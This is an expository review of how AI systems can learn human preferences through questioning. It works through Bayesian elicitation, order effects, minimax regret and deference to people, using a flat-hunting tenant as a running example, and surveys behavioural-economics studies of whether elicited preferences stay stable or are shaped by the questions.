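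*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the question with the highest information gain. It found no sign that what the models learned carried over to a task left out of training. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) accounts for the fact that people may not bother to answer the most informative question. It adjusts each question's information gain for the chance of a response, which it learns from how often people have answered questions with the same number of options.

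### What the loop needs in order to converge

With enough questions, the probabilities will settle on the person's true utility function if that function stays the same throughout, the prior gives it some probability, the system is right about how likely each answer is under each function, and the questions can distinguish between the functions. Boutilier states the first condition explicitly, writing that the utility function "never changes".

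*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the conditions about answers and questions a precise form. It considers a system that can't ask questions and only watches someone decide, such as a doctor choosing whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient has a loss of *c*, and failing to treat a sick one has a loss of 1 − *c*. The best rule for the doctor is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least *c*, so the system can find *c* from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

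The number of decisions the observer needs is proportional to 1/(*p*ε), where ε is the error it will accept and *p* measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every patient is obviously sick or obviously healthy, *p* is zero and no number of decisions will reveal *c*, because doctors with quite different values would all act the same way. If the doctor answers without error, a system that can choose its questions can narrow *c* to within a hundredth by asking seven that each halve the range, while an observer would need on the order of a hundred decisions.

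Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes find *c* when the doctor decides badly, for instance by ignoring some of the test results. But the observer has to be able to limit the rules the doctor might be using to a suitable family. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, and Laidlaw and Russell solve it by assuming that the observer can limit the rules in this way.

The first condition is doubtful in the system described in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which helps doctors plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A doctor might want the radiation to cover more than 95 per cent of the tumour while keeping the dose to the bladder below a limit. The system shows some possible plans, the doctor adjusts a target or a limit, and the system uses the change to choose the next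 plans. Chen and colleagues assume that the doctor has hidden ideal bounds and that each figure the doctor enters is a noisy estimate of one of them.

Suppose the doctor starts with a target of 95 per cent, sees that it would mean too high a dose to the bladder, and lowers it to 92. If the system gives the two figures equal weight, it will estimate the ideal target as 93.5. But Chen and colleagues themselves describe doctors as revising their goals when they see what is achievable, in which case 92 has replaced 95 and the doctor never had a target of 93.5. Averaging would be sensible if both figures were imperfect readings of a single target.

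### When answers follow the order of the options

If the person has no stable preference, the loop doesn't necessarily fail to converge. It can converge quickly on a preference that isn't there.

Suppose the tenant has a flat and asks the agent to furnish it. The agent considers two hypotheses, that price matters more to the tenant and that quality does. It gives them equal probability and assumes that the tenant's answers will match the true one 80 per cent of the time. It then asks about a bed, a desk and a sofa: "Which matters more to you here, price or quality?" The tenant says "price" each time. The probability that price matters more is now

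0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5 per cent

and most stopping rules would end the questioning here. But suppose the tenant has no view and tends to pick whatever comes first. If the agent had asked about "quality or price", it would probably have heard "quality" three times and become 98.5 per cent sure of the opposite. Asking more questions in the same order would only make it surer.

The agent can discover this by adding a third hypothesis, that the tenant picks the first option 80 per cent of the time, and asking three questions in each order. Suppose the tenant says "price" whenever price comes first and "quality" whenever quality comes first.

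| Hypothesis | Probability of the three "price" answers | Probability of the three "quality" answers | Probability of all six | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price matters more | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 1.5% |
| Quality matters more | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.004 | 1.5% |
| The tenant follows the order | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.262 | 97.0% |

The agent needs both changes. If it varies the order but keeps only the first two hypotheses, the six answers leave it at 50 per cent for each. It would treat the tenant as an unusually noisy person with a definite preference and keep asking. If it adds the third hypothesis but always puts price first, three "price" answers leave "price matters more" and "follows the order" at 49.6 per cent each. These two will stay tied however many questions it asks, because they predict the same answers.

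Once the third hypothesis is included, the agent can find the right question by choosing the one with the highest expected information gain. After three "price" answers with price first, a fourth question in that order would be expected to gain about 0.009 bits, and a question with quality first 0.28 bits. With only the first two hypotheses, both questions would have had the same expected gain. This rule can therefore lead a system to check for order effects, but only if someone has already included them among its hypotheses.

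The three hypotheses are still too crude. A person might say "price" 90 per cent of the time when it comes first and 40 per cent of the time when it comes second. They lean towards price, choosing it 65 per cent of the time overall. But they pick the first option 75 per cent of the time, so with enough questions the agent would become almost certain that they simply follow the order, and it would miss their preference for price. A better model would let a person have both a preference and an order effect, each with its own strength.

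Order is only one way a question can influence an answer. The experiments on choosing and pricing suggest that an agent should also vary the type of response, and query theory suggests varying which side the person thinks about first. Because nobody can list every influence beforehand, a cautious designer could include a general hypothesis that the answers depend on something about the questions that the system hasn't identified, and treat a poor fit between the answers and all the other hypotheses as evidence for it.

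### Acting on a range of weights

At some point the agent has to act, even if the tenant's preferences remain unclear. Suppose it has found two new flats. Flat A scores 10 for its journey and 4 for its rent, and flat B scores 5 and 8, where higher is better. If *w* is the weight the tenant gives to the journey, the utility of each flat is

*w* × (journey score) + (1 − *w*) × (rent score)

and the agent has established only that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.7. At 0.4, flat A scores 6.4 and flat B 6.8. At 0.7, flat A scores 8.2 and flat B 5.9. The flats are therefore unranked.

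*Minimax regret* is a rule for choosing without probabilities. An option's regret is how much worse it is than the best option available, and under this rule, the agent chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Flat A's maximum regret is 0.4, when *w* is 0.4, and flat B's is 2.3, when *w* is 0.7, so the agent should choose flat A.

The rule can also guide the choice of questions. Wang and Boutilier compare several procedures for reducing maximum regret with as few questions as possible. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply the rule to products with so many configurations that asking a customer about all of them would be onerous. The system can stop when the maximum regret is small enough, which gives the person a guarantee that doesn't depend on a prior, although it does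 depend on the range being right.

One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option can change the choice between the others, even if the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the agent finds a third flat, C, that is very cheap and very far away, scoring 0 for its journey and 15 for its rent. At a weight of 0.4 it scores 9, which raises flat A's maximum regret to 2.6. Flat B's is still 2.3, and flat C's is 3.7. The rule now picks flat B instead of flat A, although nothing has changed about either flat or the tenant's view of them.

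Averaging avoids this problem but needs probabilities. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, flat A scores 7.3 on average and flat B 6.35, so the agent should again choose A. But the two rules can disagree. If *w* has a 90 per cent chance of being 0.4 and a 10 per cent chance of being 0.7, flat B scores 0.13 higher on average, while minimax regret still picks flat A (leaving out flat C) because it doesn't account for how unlikely the higher weight is.

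Boutilier mentions a subtler difficulty in a footnote. The units of a utility function are arbitrary, so averaging two different functions makes sense only if their units match. The calculation for flats A and B assumes that the two weights always add up to one. Suppose the agent instead divides every score by 1 − *w*, so that a point of rent always counts as 1 and only the value of a journey point varies. This doesn't change which flat is better at any weight, but flat B's advantage at the lower weight becomes 0.67 and flat A's advantage at the higher weight becomes 7.67. With the same 90 and 10 per cent probabilities, flat A is now better on average. Boutilier suggests that readers worried about this treat utility as a sum of money, which would favour the second calculation if points of rent stand for pounds.

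A third option is to ask another question. If all the weights are equally likely, choosing flat A has an expected loss of only 0.03, so even a perfect answer could not improve the decision by more than that on average. An agent that averages over the weights would probably stop, while one that uses minimax regret would look at the worst case of 0.4 and might ask another question.

All this assumes that the tenant has an exact weight between 0.4 and 0.7 that the agent doesn't know. If the tenant's own preference is incomplete, there is no exact weight to ask about, and the probabilities in the averages don't refer to anything. The tenant might still give a definite answer to another question, but that answer could depend on how the question was worded. Minimax regret is easier to justify here because it doesn't need an exact weight, but it still makes the choice by a rule that the tenant hasn't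 agreed to.

### Leaving the decision to the person

The remaining option is to let the tenant choose. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a system whose only objective is the person's benefit can carry out its own proposal, leave things as they are, or defer to her, in which case she accepts or blocks the proposal. They first assume that she has a single utility function.

If the person never makes mistakes, deferring to her is never worse than acting, and it is always the best choice for a system that is unsure what she wants. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the system is certain of her preferences, deferring is never the best choice. If she makes mistakes and the system is also uncertain, the best choice depends on how large the mistakes and the uncertainty are. In 1,000 simulations, a system that kept a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred.

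Flats A and B show how demanding this can be. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.7 are equally likely, the agent's expected loss from choosing flat A itself is 0.03. If it defers to a tenant who picks the wrong flat a fixed share of the time, whatever the weight, its expected loss is about equal to that share. It should therefore defer only if the tenant is wrong less than about 3 per cent of the time.

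Benavoli and colleagues showed that forced choices make a person who can't compare two options look as though she makes mistakes. A few reversals could easily push the tenant's apparent error rate above 3 per cent, and the agent would then stop deferring on the decisions she finds hardest.

They propose letting the person say that two options are incomparable and having the system learn several utility functions. They prove that, if she makes no mistakes, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that neither acting nor doing nothing is definitely better. They conclude that safe AI systems need to represent incomplete preferences.

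This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the proofs support. A system with a single utility function may still defer if it is uncertain enough, so incomplete preferences are not necessary for deference. They also don't guarantee it, because when an option isn't dominated, the system merely has no decisive reason to reject it. If deferring and acting are incomparable, a designer who wants deference would have to add something that makes the system defer, such as a rule that it hands over the decision whenever it can't rank the options. But developers can easily remove one false reason for not deferring by letting people answer that they cannot compare the options.

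Penalising a system for asking questions can also stop it from deferring to people. Boutilier assigns every question a penalty so that a system won't bother people for no benefit. Benavoli and colleagues show that once messages carry a penalty, a system that is certain of a person's preferences never defers to her, even if she makes no mistakes. They advise people who want to keep supervising a system not to penalise it for sending messages. Frequent messages would be tiresome for someone who just wants a desk, so designers might keep the penalty for routine questions and drop it for decisions that are serious or hard to reverse.

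Deferring doesn't remove order effects either. If an agent is 97 per cent sure that the tenant's choices depend on the order of the options, it can't find out what they want by asking them to pick between a cheap sofa and a well-made one, because they will probably pick whichever comes first. It could at least randomise the order, so that its own habits of presentation don't determine the choice, and tell the tenant that their earlier answers changed with the wording. The tenant might then think harder about the sofa, or say that either will do.

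## Whether repeating questions makes answers settle

If the agent keeps asking, the tenant's answers will probably become more consistent. Suppose that after an evening of questions they point steadily to £9 a minute. If £9 is a preference that the agent has recovered, it should pass four tests:

- *Retest.* The tenant gives the same answers to the same questions on a later occasion.
- *Agreement across frames.* Choosing between flats, naming rents and any other way of asking all imply about £9.
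- *Independence from the starting point.* The tenant would still have arrived at £9 if the agent had begun with a different question or mentioned a different figure.
- *Prediction.* The figure predicts what the tenant later does, such as which flats they turn down.

A tenant can pass some of these tests without having a stable preference. Someone who always picks the first option will pass a retest if the agent keeps the options in the same order. A tenant can also fail a retest for a good reason, such as a change of job. Running all four tests therefore helps, but most studies run only one or two.

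### The discovered-preference hypothesis

Plott and Grether set out to discredit preference reversals but ended up confirming them. Plott later proposed a reason why practice might remove them. His *discovered preference hypothesis*, which he put forward in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), holds that people have stable preferences but can't consult them immediately. They have to discover their own attitude to risk, for example, much as they discover facts about the world. If so, beginners' answers are a poor guide to what they want, but should improve with practice and feedback. This would help value learning, because a system could treat early contradictions as temporary and keep asking.

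Some evidence supports the hypothesis that answers settle with repetition. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews several experiments in which the usual gap between buying and selling prices shrank over repeated auctions. List found that the gap was smallest among the most experienced sports card traders. People can also learn to avoid preference reversals. Chu and Chu used a money pump to take money from people whose choices between bets contradicted the prices they put on them. These people soon became consistent, and stayed so when they moved on to new bets.

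Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about ordinary life from the money pump, since people seldom lose money within minutes of contradicting themselves. The money pump also doesn't show that people discovered what they wanted. An agent that charged the tenant £50 for every contradiction would presumably get consistent answers too, whether or not they reflected what the tenant wanted.

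Ordinary markets could correct people more gently, through what Loomes and colleagues call *market discipline*. This corrects only mistakes that lose someone a good trade. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to its owner, but she asks £6. If the market price is £5, she misses a sale that would have left her better off, so she has a reason to ask for less next time. If the price is £8, she sells the ticket and never learns that £6 was too high. After enough rounds, the price should reflect what the ticket is worth to people on the margin between selling and keeping it, but other people's asking prices could stay wrong indefinitely.

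### Prices that pull valuations towards them

The owner who asked £6 and saw a price of £5 might lower her asking price for another reason. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) describe *shaping*, in which people move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, even when those prices carry no information about what the goods are worth to them. Discipline and shaping would both bring her asking price closer to £5, so the change doesn't show whether she has discovered more about what the good is worth to her.

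Shaping could also explain why the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks. Many of the experiments used second-price auctions. When people are buying, the price in these auctions is the second-highest bid, which is more than most of them offered, so if bids drift towards the price, most will rise. When people are selling, the price is the second-lowest asking price, so if asking prices drift towards it, most will fall. The gap would then shrink even if nobody had learned what the goods were worth to them.

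Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran repeated ten-person auctions for coffee mugs under two pricing rules. Under the second-price rule, bids rose and asking prices fell, as usual. They then used the ninth price, which was below most bids when people were buying and above most asking prices when they were selling, and bids fell while asking prices rose. If practice had been revealing what a mug was worth to each person, the gap between bids and asking prices should have narrowed under both rules.

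Loomes and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to control for shaping. The gap between buying and selling prices still shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not become less common. Practice may therefore make answers agree across some frames but not others.

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) separated shaping from discipline in an experiment with 204 students. Each student owned a lottery and said, for each sum on a list, whether they would sell at that price. The market price was the median asking price, and students who had asked for less sold their lottery. Each market ran for eight rounds.

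In one test, the lottery offered a 5 per cent chance of £50 and otherwise paid £1, for an average payout of £3.45. Before the first round, the students predicted the price in another group by picking a range from a list. Half of them saw a list that began with "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle, while the other half saw one that began with £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle. Both lists covered every possible price, so the students could learn nothing about the lottery from either. Even so, the median asking price in the first round was £10.05 for students with the high list and £5.40 for those with the low one.

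The difference can't be due to market discipline, because nobody had seen a market price yet. Seven rounds of market discipline then removed only part of it. The median market price fell from £10 to £5.70 in groups with the high list, and from £6.30 to £4.20 in groups with the low list. A curve that Isoni and colleagues fitted to the prices suggested that they would level off at about £6.35 and £4.75 rather than meet, although the statistical evidence for this remaining gap was fairly weak.

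In another test, some students had a lottery worth £3.40 on average but traded alongside people with better ones, so the price was always between £7 and £9. Almost all of them sold in at least six of the first seven rounds, for far more than the lottery was likely to be worth to them, so they had no trading mistakes to correct. Their average asking price nevertheless rose from £4.64 to £5.67. In a control market, where everybody had the £3.40 lottery, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. Low prices also lowered the valuations of students with a valuable lottery, but the effect was weaker.

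Isoni and colleagues then put the students with the cheap lottery into new markets with each other. Their average asking price dropped to £5.35 before they saw any prices there, which suggests that they still had some idea of what the lottery was worth to them despite the earlier high prices. But after eight more rounds, the average market price was still £4.42, compared with £3.68 in the control markets. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but that irrelevant prices can have a lasting influence on what they report.

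They also found that over the rounds, asking prices became more alike within each group and less alike between groups. An observer who saw only one group could easily have thought that its members were discovering what the lottery was worth. An agent that questions one tenant once could make a similar mistake about the tenant's preferences.

### Orderly answers around an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments in which people valued familiar products and simple experiences after considering an arbitrary number, sometimes taken from their own social security number. This number strongly affected their first valuations. Their later valuations were coherent with the first ones, in that people offered sensibly more for a better product or a larger amount.

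This could mislead an agent. Suppose it first asks whether the tenant would pay £5 a month for each minute saved. It then asks what various savings are worth, and the tenant says £70 for 10 minutes, £140 for 20 and £210 for 30. If it had started with £20 instead, the tenant might have said £130, £260 and £390. Both sets of answers fit a constant value per minute, £7 in the first case and £13 in the second. The near flat costs £300 more and saves 30 minutes, so the agent would reserve the far flat if it started with £5 and the near one if it started with £20.

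A check for contradictions would not reveal the problem. The tenant's answers might also pass a retest, because Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a good did not reduce the effect and that market forces did not necessarily do so either. The answers' only flaw is that they depend on the starting point. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a model in which preferences are malleable until a person's first decision "imprints" them, after which they are largely fixed. If this model is right, an agent that asks fifty questions may just get a very precise estimate of the effect of the first question.

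The later answers still contain some information. In both versions of the example, the tenant values 30 minutes three times as much as 10, and would prefer the shorter journey at equal rent. An agent could rely on these relative judgements whatever figure it started with. But its choice between the near and far flats depends on how much money the tenant says the time is worth, which the opening question influenced.

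### What kind of practice makes choices consistent

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between the view that people discover their preferences and the view that they construct them. They think that people construct preferences when they are new to something, and that the preferences become stable with experience. To learn which kinds of experience matter, they had 84 students choose between annoying noises, which they assumed nobody had practised before. The noises differed in loudness, length and how much students earned for listening.

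The students began with 20 trials of one of four kinds. Some only read descriptions of noises, and others also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which the two noises were identical except that one paid less. The last group made hard choices with trade-offs, such as enduring a louder noise for more money. Then all the students made 45 choices between ten new noises, listened to each noise they chose, and divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each one. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a choice as a *violation* if the student later gave more points to the noise they had turned down.

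Violations became less common over the 45 choices in three of the groups. Among students who had heard noises without choosing between them, for example, the rate fell from 35 to 21 per cent. The remaining group, which had begun with hard choices, showed no significant trend. Hoeffler and Ariely infer that these students had already settled their preferences in the first 20 trials. This is plausible, but the total number of violations did not differ significantly in any of the planned comparisons between groups.

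The differences in confidence were clearer. Students who began with easy choices were more confident in their later choices than those who began with hard ones, but no more consistent. The students who had heard noises without choosing became less confident as they met real trade-offs. An agent that tries to put the tenant at ease by opening with easy questions, such as whether they would like the same flat for less money, could therefore make the tenant surer of their answers without making the answers more stable.

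In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all six ovens that had appeared. In the first half of the study, 60 per cent of their choices were ovens they later rated below another in the same set. This fell to 49 per cent in the second half. Choosing at random would give a figure of about two thirds, so even the later choices were far from settled. The students nevertheless became steadily more confident about how much weight they gave to price, power and capacity.

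Hoeffler and Ariely compared students' choices with their ratings, so fewer violations mean that the two agreed better. But the students gave their ratings right after their last choices, so late choices would match the ratings better than early ones even if the students' preferences kept drifting throughout. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test the students again on another day.

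They also point out that experience can change a preference rather than settle it. Most people dislike their first sip of beer, and many come to prefer the bitter kinds. It would be odd to say that these people had liked bitter beer all along without knowing it. Similarly, a tenant who values a minute at £9 now and £15 after a winter of crowded trains may have had a sound preference both times.

### Preferences that fade after the decision

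Answers can also settle just long enough for a person to decide. When Simon and colleagues had students choose between two job offers, the students' ratings of each job's features shifted in favour of the job they were choosing, then shifted back within a week. Simon and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 82 students, to find out how soon the ratings shift back. These students chose between the same two offers and then between two more, which differed in things like the wait for promotion and whether old friends worked there.

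Within about 15 minutes, ratings had returned roughly to their original levels in three of the four groups of students, grouped by which job they chose. The exception was the group that chose the better-paid job from the original pair, and Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for it. The weights that students gave to salary, holidays and other aspects of the jobs also took longer to recover. In the first experiment, students came to give 1.3 points more weight to the aspects where their chosen job was better than to those where it was worse, and a week later the difference was still 0.4 points.

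This fading is some of the best evidence that people have stable preferences to return to. The students' original ratings also tended to favour the job they later chose, so the decision seems to have exaggerated their existing preferences rather than replaced them. But these are group averages, which can return to their old level even if individual students' ratings do not. The experimenters had also told the students that the offers were no longer available, so the students had little reason to keep defending their choice. Simon and colleagues suspect that the shifts last longer when people keep returning to a decision, or when the features are new to them.

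It is unclear how this fits with imprinting. People may remember a figure they have named, such as a price, better than they remember how much a private office seemed to matter. The timing of a retest also matters. If the agent repeats its questions five minutes after the tenant has picked the near flat, the answers may still be tilted towards that flat, so answers from a week later would be better evidence.

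### The same kidney patients, several days apart

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed retest of this kind for AI alignment. Members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes. Participants made 60 such choices in a session lasting about 22 minutes, and came back for up to four more sessions, usually about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. The people who dropped out may well have been less consistent.

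Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, each patient had the advantage on two features and the rest were equal. In the last two, each patient had the advantage on four features. Keswani and colleagues randomised the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to stop people from recognising the repeated comparisons.

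On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured the same patient. Twenty per cent is more than half the rate expected from someone who flipped a coin every time, who would depart from their own majority answer 34 to 38 per cent of the time over six to ten showings. If people departed from their usual answer independently 20 per cent of the time, any two of their answers would agree about 68 per cent of the time, about the same rate as in the small retest of preferences between chatbot replies.

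People changed their answers more when their other choices implied that the two patients were close, when they took more features into account, and, to a lesser extent, when they spent longer deciding. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes are not just random noise. But the result about close patients doesn't establish this, because someone with fixed preferences who made the random errors that Bradley–Terry assumes would also contradict themselves most on close comparisons. Some of the inconsistency could also be due to the order in which people read the features, since the layout changed at every showing.

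Comparing whole sessions gives better evidence that preferences changed. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which would not be expected if people had fixed preferences and made random errors. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the passage of time explains very little of the disagreement.

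They then divided people into four groups using median splits on how consistently each person answered the repeated comparisons and how well that person's session models agreed.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a fairly simple rule and simplified it further |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a more complicated rule and simplified it |
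| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their importance |

Keswani and colleagues measure the total change in features' importance by adding up the changes from one session to the next, so the total can only increase. The sharp rise they report over the sessions in the last group is therefore less striking than it seems.

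The prediction results are more informative. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For those 153 people, models trained on the first session also became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, as did models trained on the third and fourth sessions. Random errors would have made the predictions poor, but not progressively worse. Some of these people must therefore have been changing how they decided, at least in the sense that their earlier answers became a poorer guide to their later ones.

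Many of the people whose answers were stable had begun to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been tired and looked for a way to finish sooner, in which case an AI system should probably go by their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out which considerations they cared about, in which case it should go by the later ones. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

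Keswani and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their study. The patients were hypothetical, the participants were not doctors, and the experiment lasted days rather than months. They mainly tested retest agreement and prediction, with a smaller check across frames, and did not deliberately start people from different points. At the end of the fifth session, they asked people to rate and rank the features and to describe their strategy in words, and they report differences between these accounts and the preferences they had inferred from the choices.

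### Telling four kinds of settling apart

The tenant's steady £9 a minute could have at least four explanations. The tenant may have *discovered* what a minute had always been worth to them. The agent's questions may have *shaped* the answers, for instance by mentioning certain figures. The tenant may *remember* their earlier answers and repeat them to seem consistent. Or they may have *simplified* the problem by adopting a rule of thumb that leaves out things they care about. All four would improve agreement on a retest, but they predict different results when the agent changes something.

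| Cause of settling | New flats that £9 a minute should rank | A fresh start from a different figure | A large difference in a feature the tenant seems to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Consistent with earlier answers | Same final value | Changes the choice |
| Shaping | Consistent with earlier answers | Different final value | Changes the choice |
| Remembered answers | No more consistent than at the start | Depends on what the tenant remembers | Changes the choice |
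| Simplification | Consistent with earlier answers | Could be either | Does not change the choice |

The agent can use new questions to distinguish remembered answers from discovery, shaping and simplification. It can show the tenant flats with different rents and journeys that are as easy to rank using the £9 value as the old ones were. A tenant who was only repeating earlier answers will have none to repeat. This test fails if the tenant remembers the £9 figure and applies it to every new flat, so the agent should also change the form of the question, for example by describing journeys in hours per week and asking which flat the tenant would take.

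A researcher can distinguish simplification from discovery and shaping by asking a question in which the options differ greatly on a neglected feature. For example, if someone in the kidney study always chooses the patient who would gain the most years of life, the researcher could offer a choice between two patients, one of whom would gain one more year but is far more likely to reject the kidney. If the person has learned that years of life matter most but still cares about rejection, they should choose the other patient. If they have stopped reading the other features, they won't. Someone who really cares only about years of life won't either, so the researcher should repeat the question when the person is rested and has only a few choices to make.

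Starting again from a different figure distinguishes discovering a preference from shaping it, but this is difficult with one person because their earlier answers may affect their later ones. Isoni and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different people different starting points. That method can show that a procedure shapes answers on average, but not whether it shaped this tenant's answers. The best the agent can do is wait a week or more and begin again with a much higher or lower figure. If the tenant arrives at £9 again, either £9 was a real preference or the first evening's questions are still affecting their answers. If they arrive at £13 and nothing in their life has changed, the agent has good reason to think its own questions produced at least one of the two figures.

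The tenant's later behaviour can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's questions. Suppose the agent settles on £13 and reserves the near flat, and a year later the tenant moves farther out to save £300 a month. £13 may have been too high from the beginning, or the tenant, after a year of short journeys and high rent, may now value each minute saved less than they did when they first arrived in the city.

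## Whether reflection produces preferences people stand by

When the tenant's answers conflict, the agent can show them the conflict instead of asking more questions. It could explain that choosing the near flat at £1,500 implies a minute is worth £10 or more, while the matching rent of £1,450 implies about £8.30, and let the tenant change either answer. Repeating questions can't show which of two answers a person would take back, so one correction could be more useful to the agent than another fifty questions. But people dislike being caught in a contradiction. A tenant who quickly raises the matching rent to £1,500 may have corrected a mistake, or may just want the two answers to agree.

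### Arguments for and against an axiom

Researchers have studied this mostly with choices under risk, where contradictions are easy to define exactly. The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one common version, people imagine drawing one of 100 tickets and choose between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
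| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | Nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | £5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A and D, which violates Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so according to the principle they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

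Savage violated his own principle when Allais put such a problem to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking about it, Savage reversed his preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais saw no error, because a person can reasonably value being certain of a fortune, and only A offers that certainty.

Slovic and Tversky tested in 1974 whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people a version of the problem. People who violated the principle then read an argument for it, and people who obeyed it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. This counts against the idea that violations are slips that people will correct once they notice them, although the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

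The same design gave a similar result with 147 people and real payments. About 41 per cent violated the principle before reading the arguments, and about the same share did afterwards, though many individuals switched. Of the 60 who violated it at first, 32 obeyed it after reading the argument for it, while 31 of the 87 who obeyed it at first switched to Allais's pattern after reading his argument. If the experimenters had argued only for the principle, and those 87 had kept obeying it, 81 per cent would have ended up obeying it and the violations would have looked like mistakes. An agent that explains only why the tenant's answers ought to agree is in effect using this one-sided version.

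A change of answer also doesn't show why the person changed it. In the 1970s, some experimenters inspired by Allais elicited people's reasons as well and claimed to draw conclusions about rationality from them. Mongin (2019) considers this approach forgotten and recommends that decision theorists try it again.

### Changing the choice or changing the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people correct either side of a conflict between the axioms they selected and the choices they made. People first decided whether they wanted their choices to follow each of six axioms, including transitivity and the independence axiom, which rules out Allais's pattern. These decisions had real consequences. For example, if someone selected transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the computer chose A over C for them. If they had not selected it, they made the last choice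 themselves. On average across the axioms, about 85 per cent of people selected each one.

People then chose between lotteries that were likely to lead them to violate the axioms. Those who had selected an axiom violated it about as often as those who had not. Finally, they saw each conflict between an axiom they had selected and their lottery choices, and could change the choices, drop the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything as it was. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, dropped the axiom in 13 per cent, and kept both the axiom and the conflicting choices in just over a third. For the axiom that Allais's problem tests, only 34 per cent changed their choices, and 16 per cent dropped the axiom.

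People who only wanted to look consistent could just as well have dropped the axiom as changed their choices. But they may have felt that a rule looked more respectable than a bet. To check whether people would approve any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck included *control axioms*, which reversed the real ones. For instance, the control version of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. People selected control axioms only about 10 per cent of the time, and when they saw a conflict, they were much more likely to drop a control axiom than a real one.

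This shows that people responded to what the rules said, but it doesn't rule out every kind of deference. Someone who wants to impress an experimenter can see that transitivity is the more sensible rule and select it without caring whether their own choices follow it. Some people may also have misunderstood the rules. A table in Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix implies that about a third of the 60 per cent who selected all six axioms also selected at least one control axiom, which contradicts an axiom they had endorsed.

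Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter experiment online. People with lower scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist a tempting wrong answer, were more likely to revise their choices to follow the axiom. Those who revised their choices did so very quickly. The speed could mean that they strongly preferred to follow the axiom, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, or that they noticed a mismatch and removed it without much thought.

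### Reconsidering a retirement investment

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried a similar procedure in a more practical setting. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, which determined how much they could spend each year from the age of 65. Some questions presented the same investments in different ways. For example, one might describe a gamble as two stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and another as a single 25 per cent chance. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session, 26.1 per cent had initially made different choices in two such questions.

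The students then saw their answers to pairs of questions side by side. They said whether it made sense to choose the same way in both, and could change one answer, both or neither. As a placebo, about half of the opportunities to revise involved answers that were already consistent. The returning students revised inconsistent answers 46.0 per cent of the time, but consistent ones only 1.9 per cent. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible cases, and circular preferences from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

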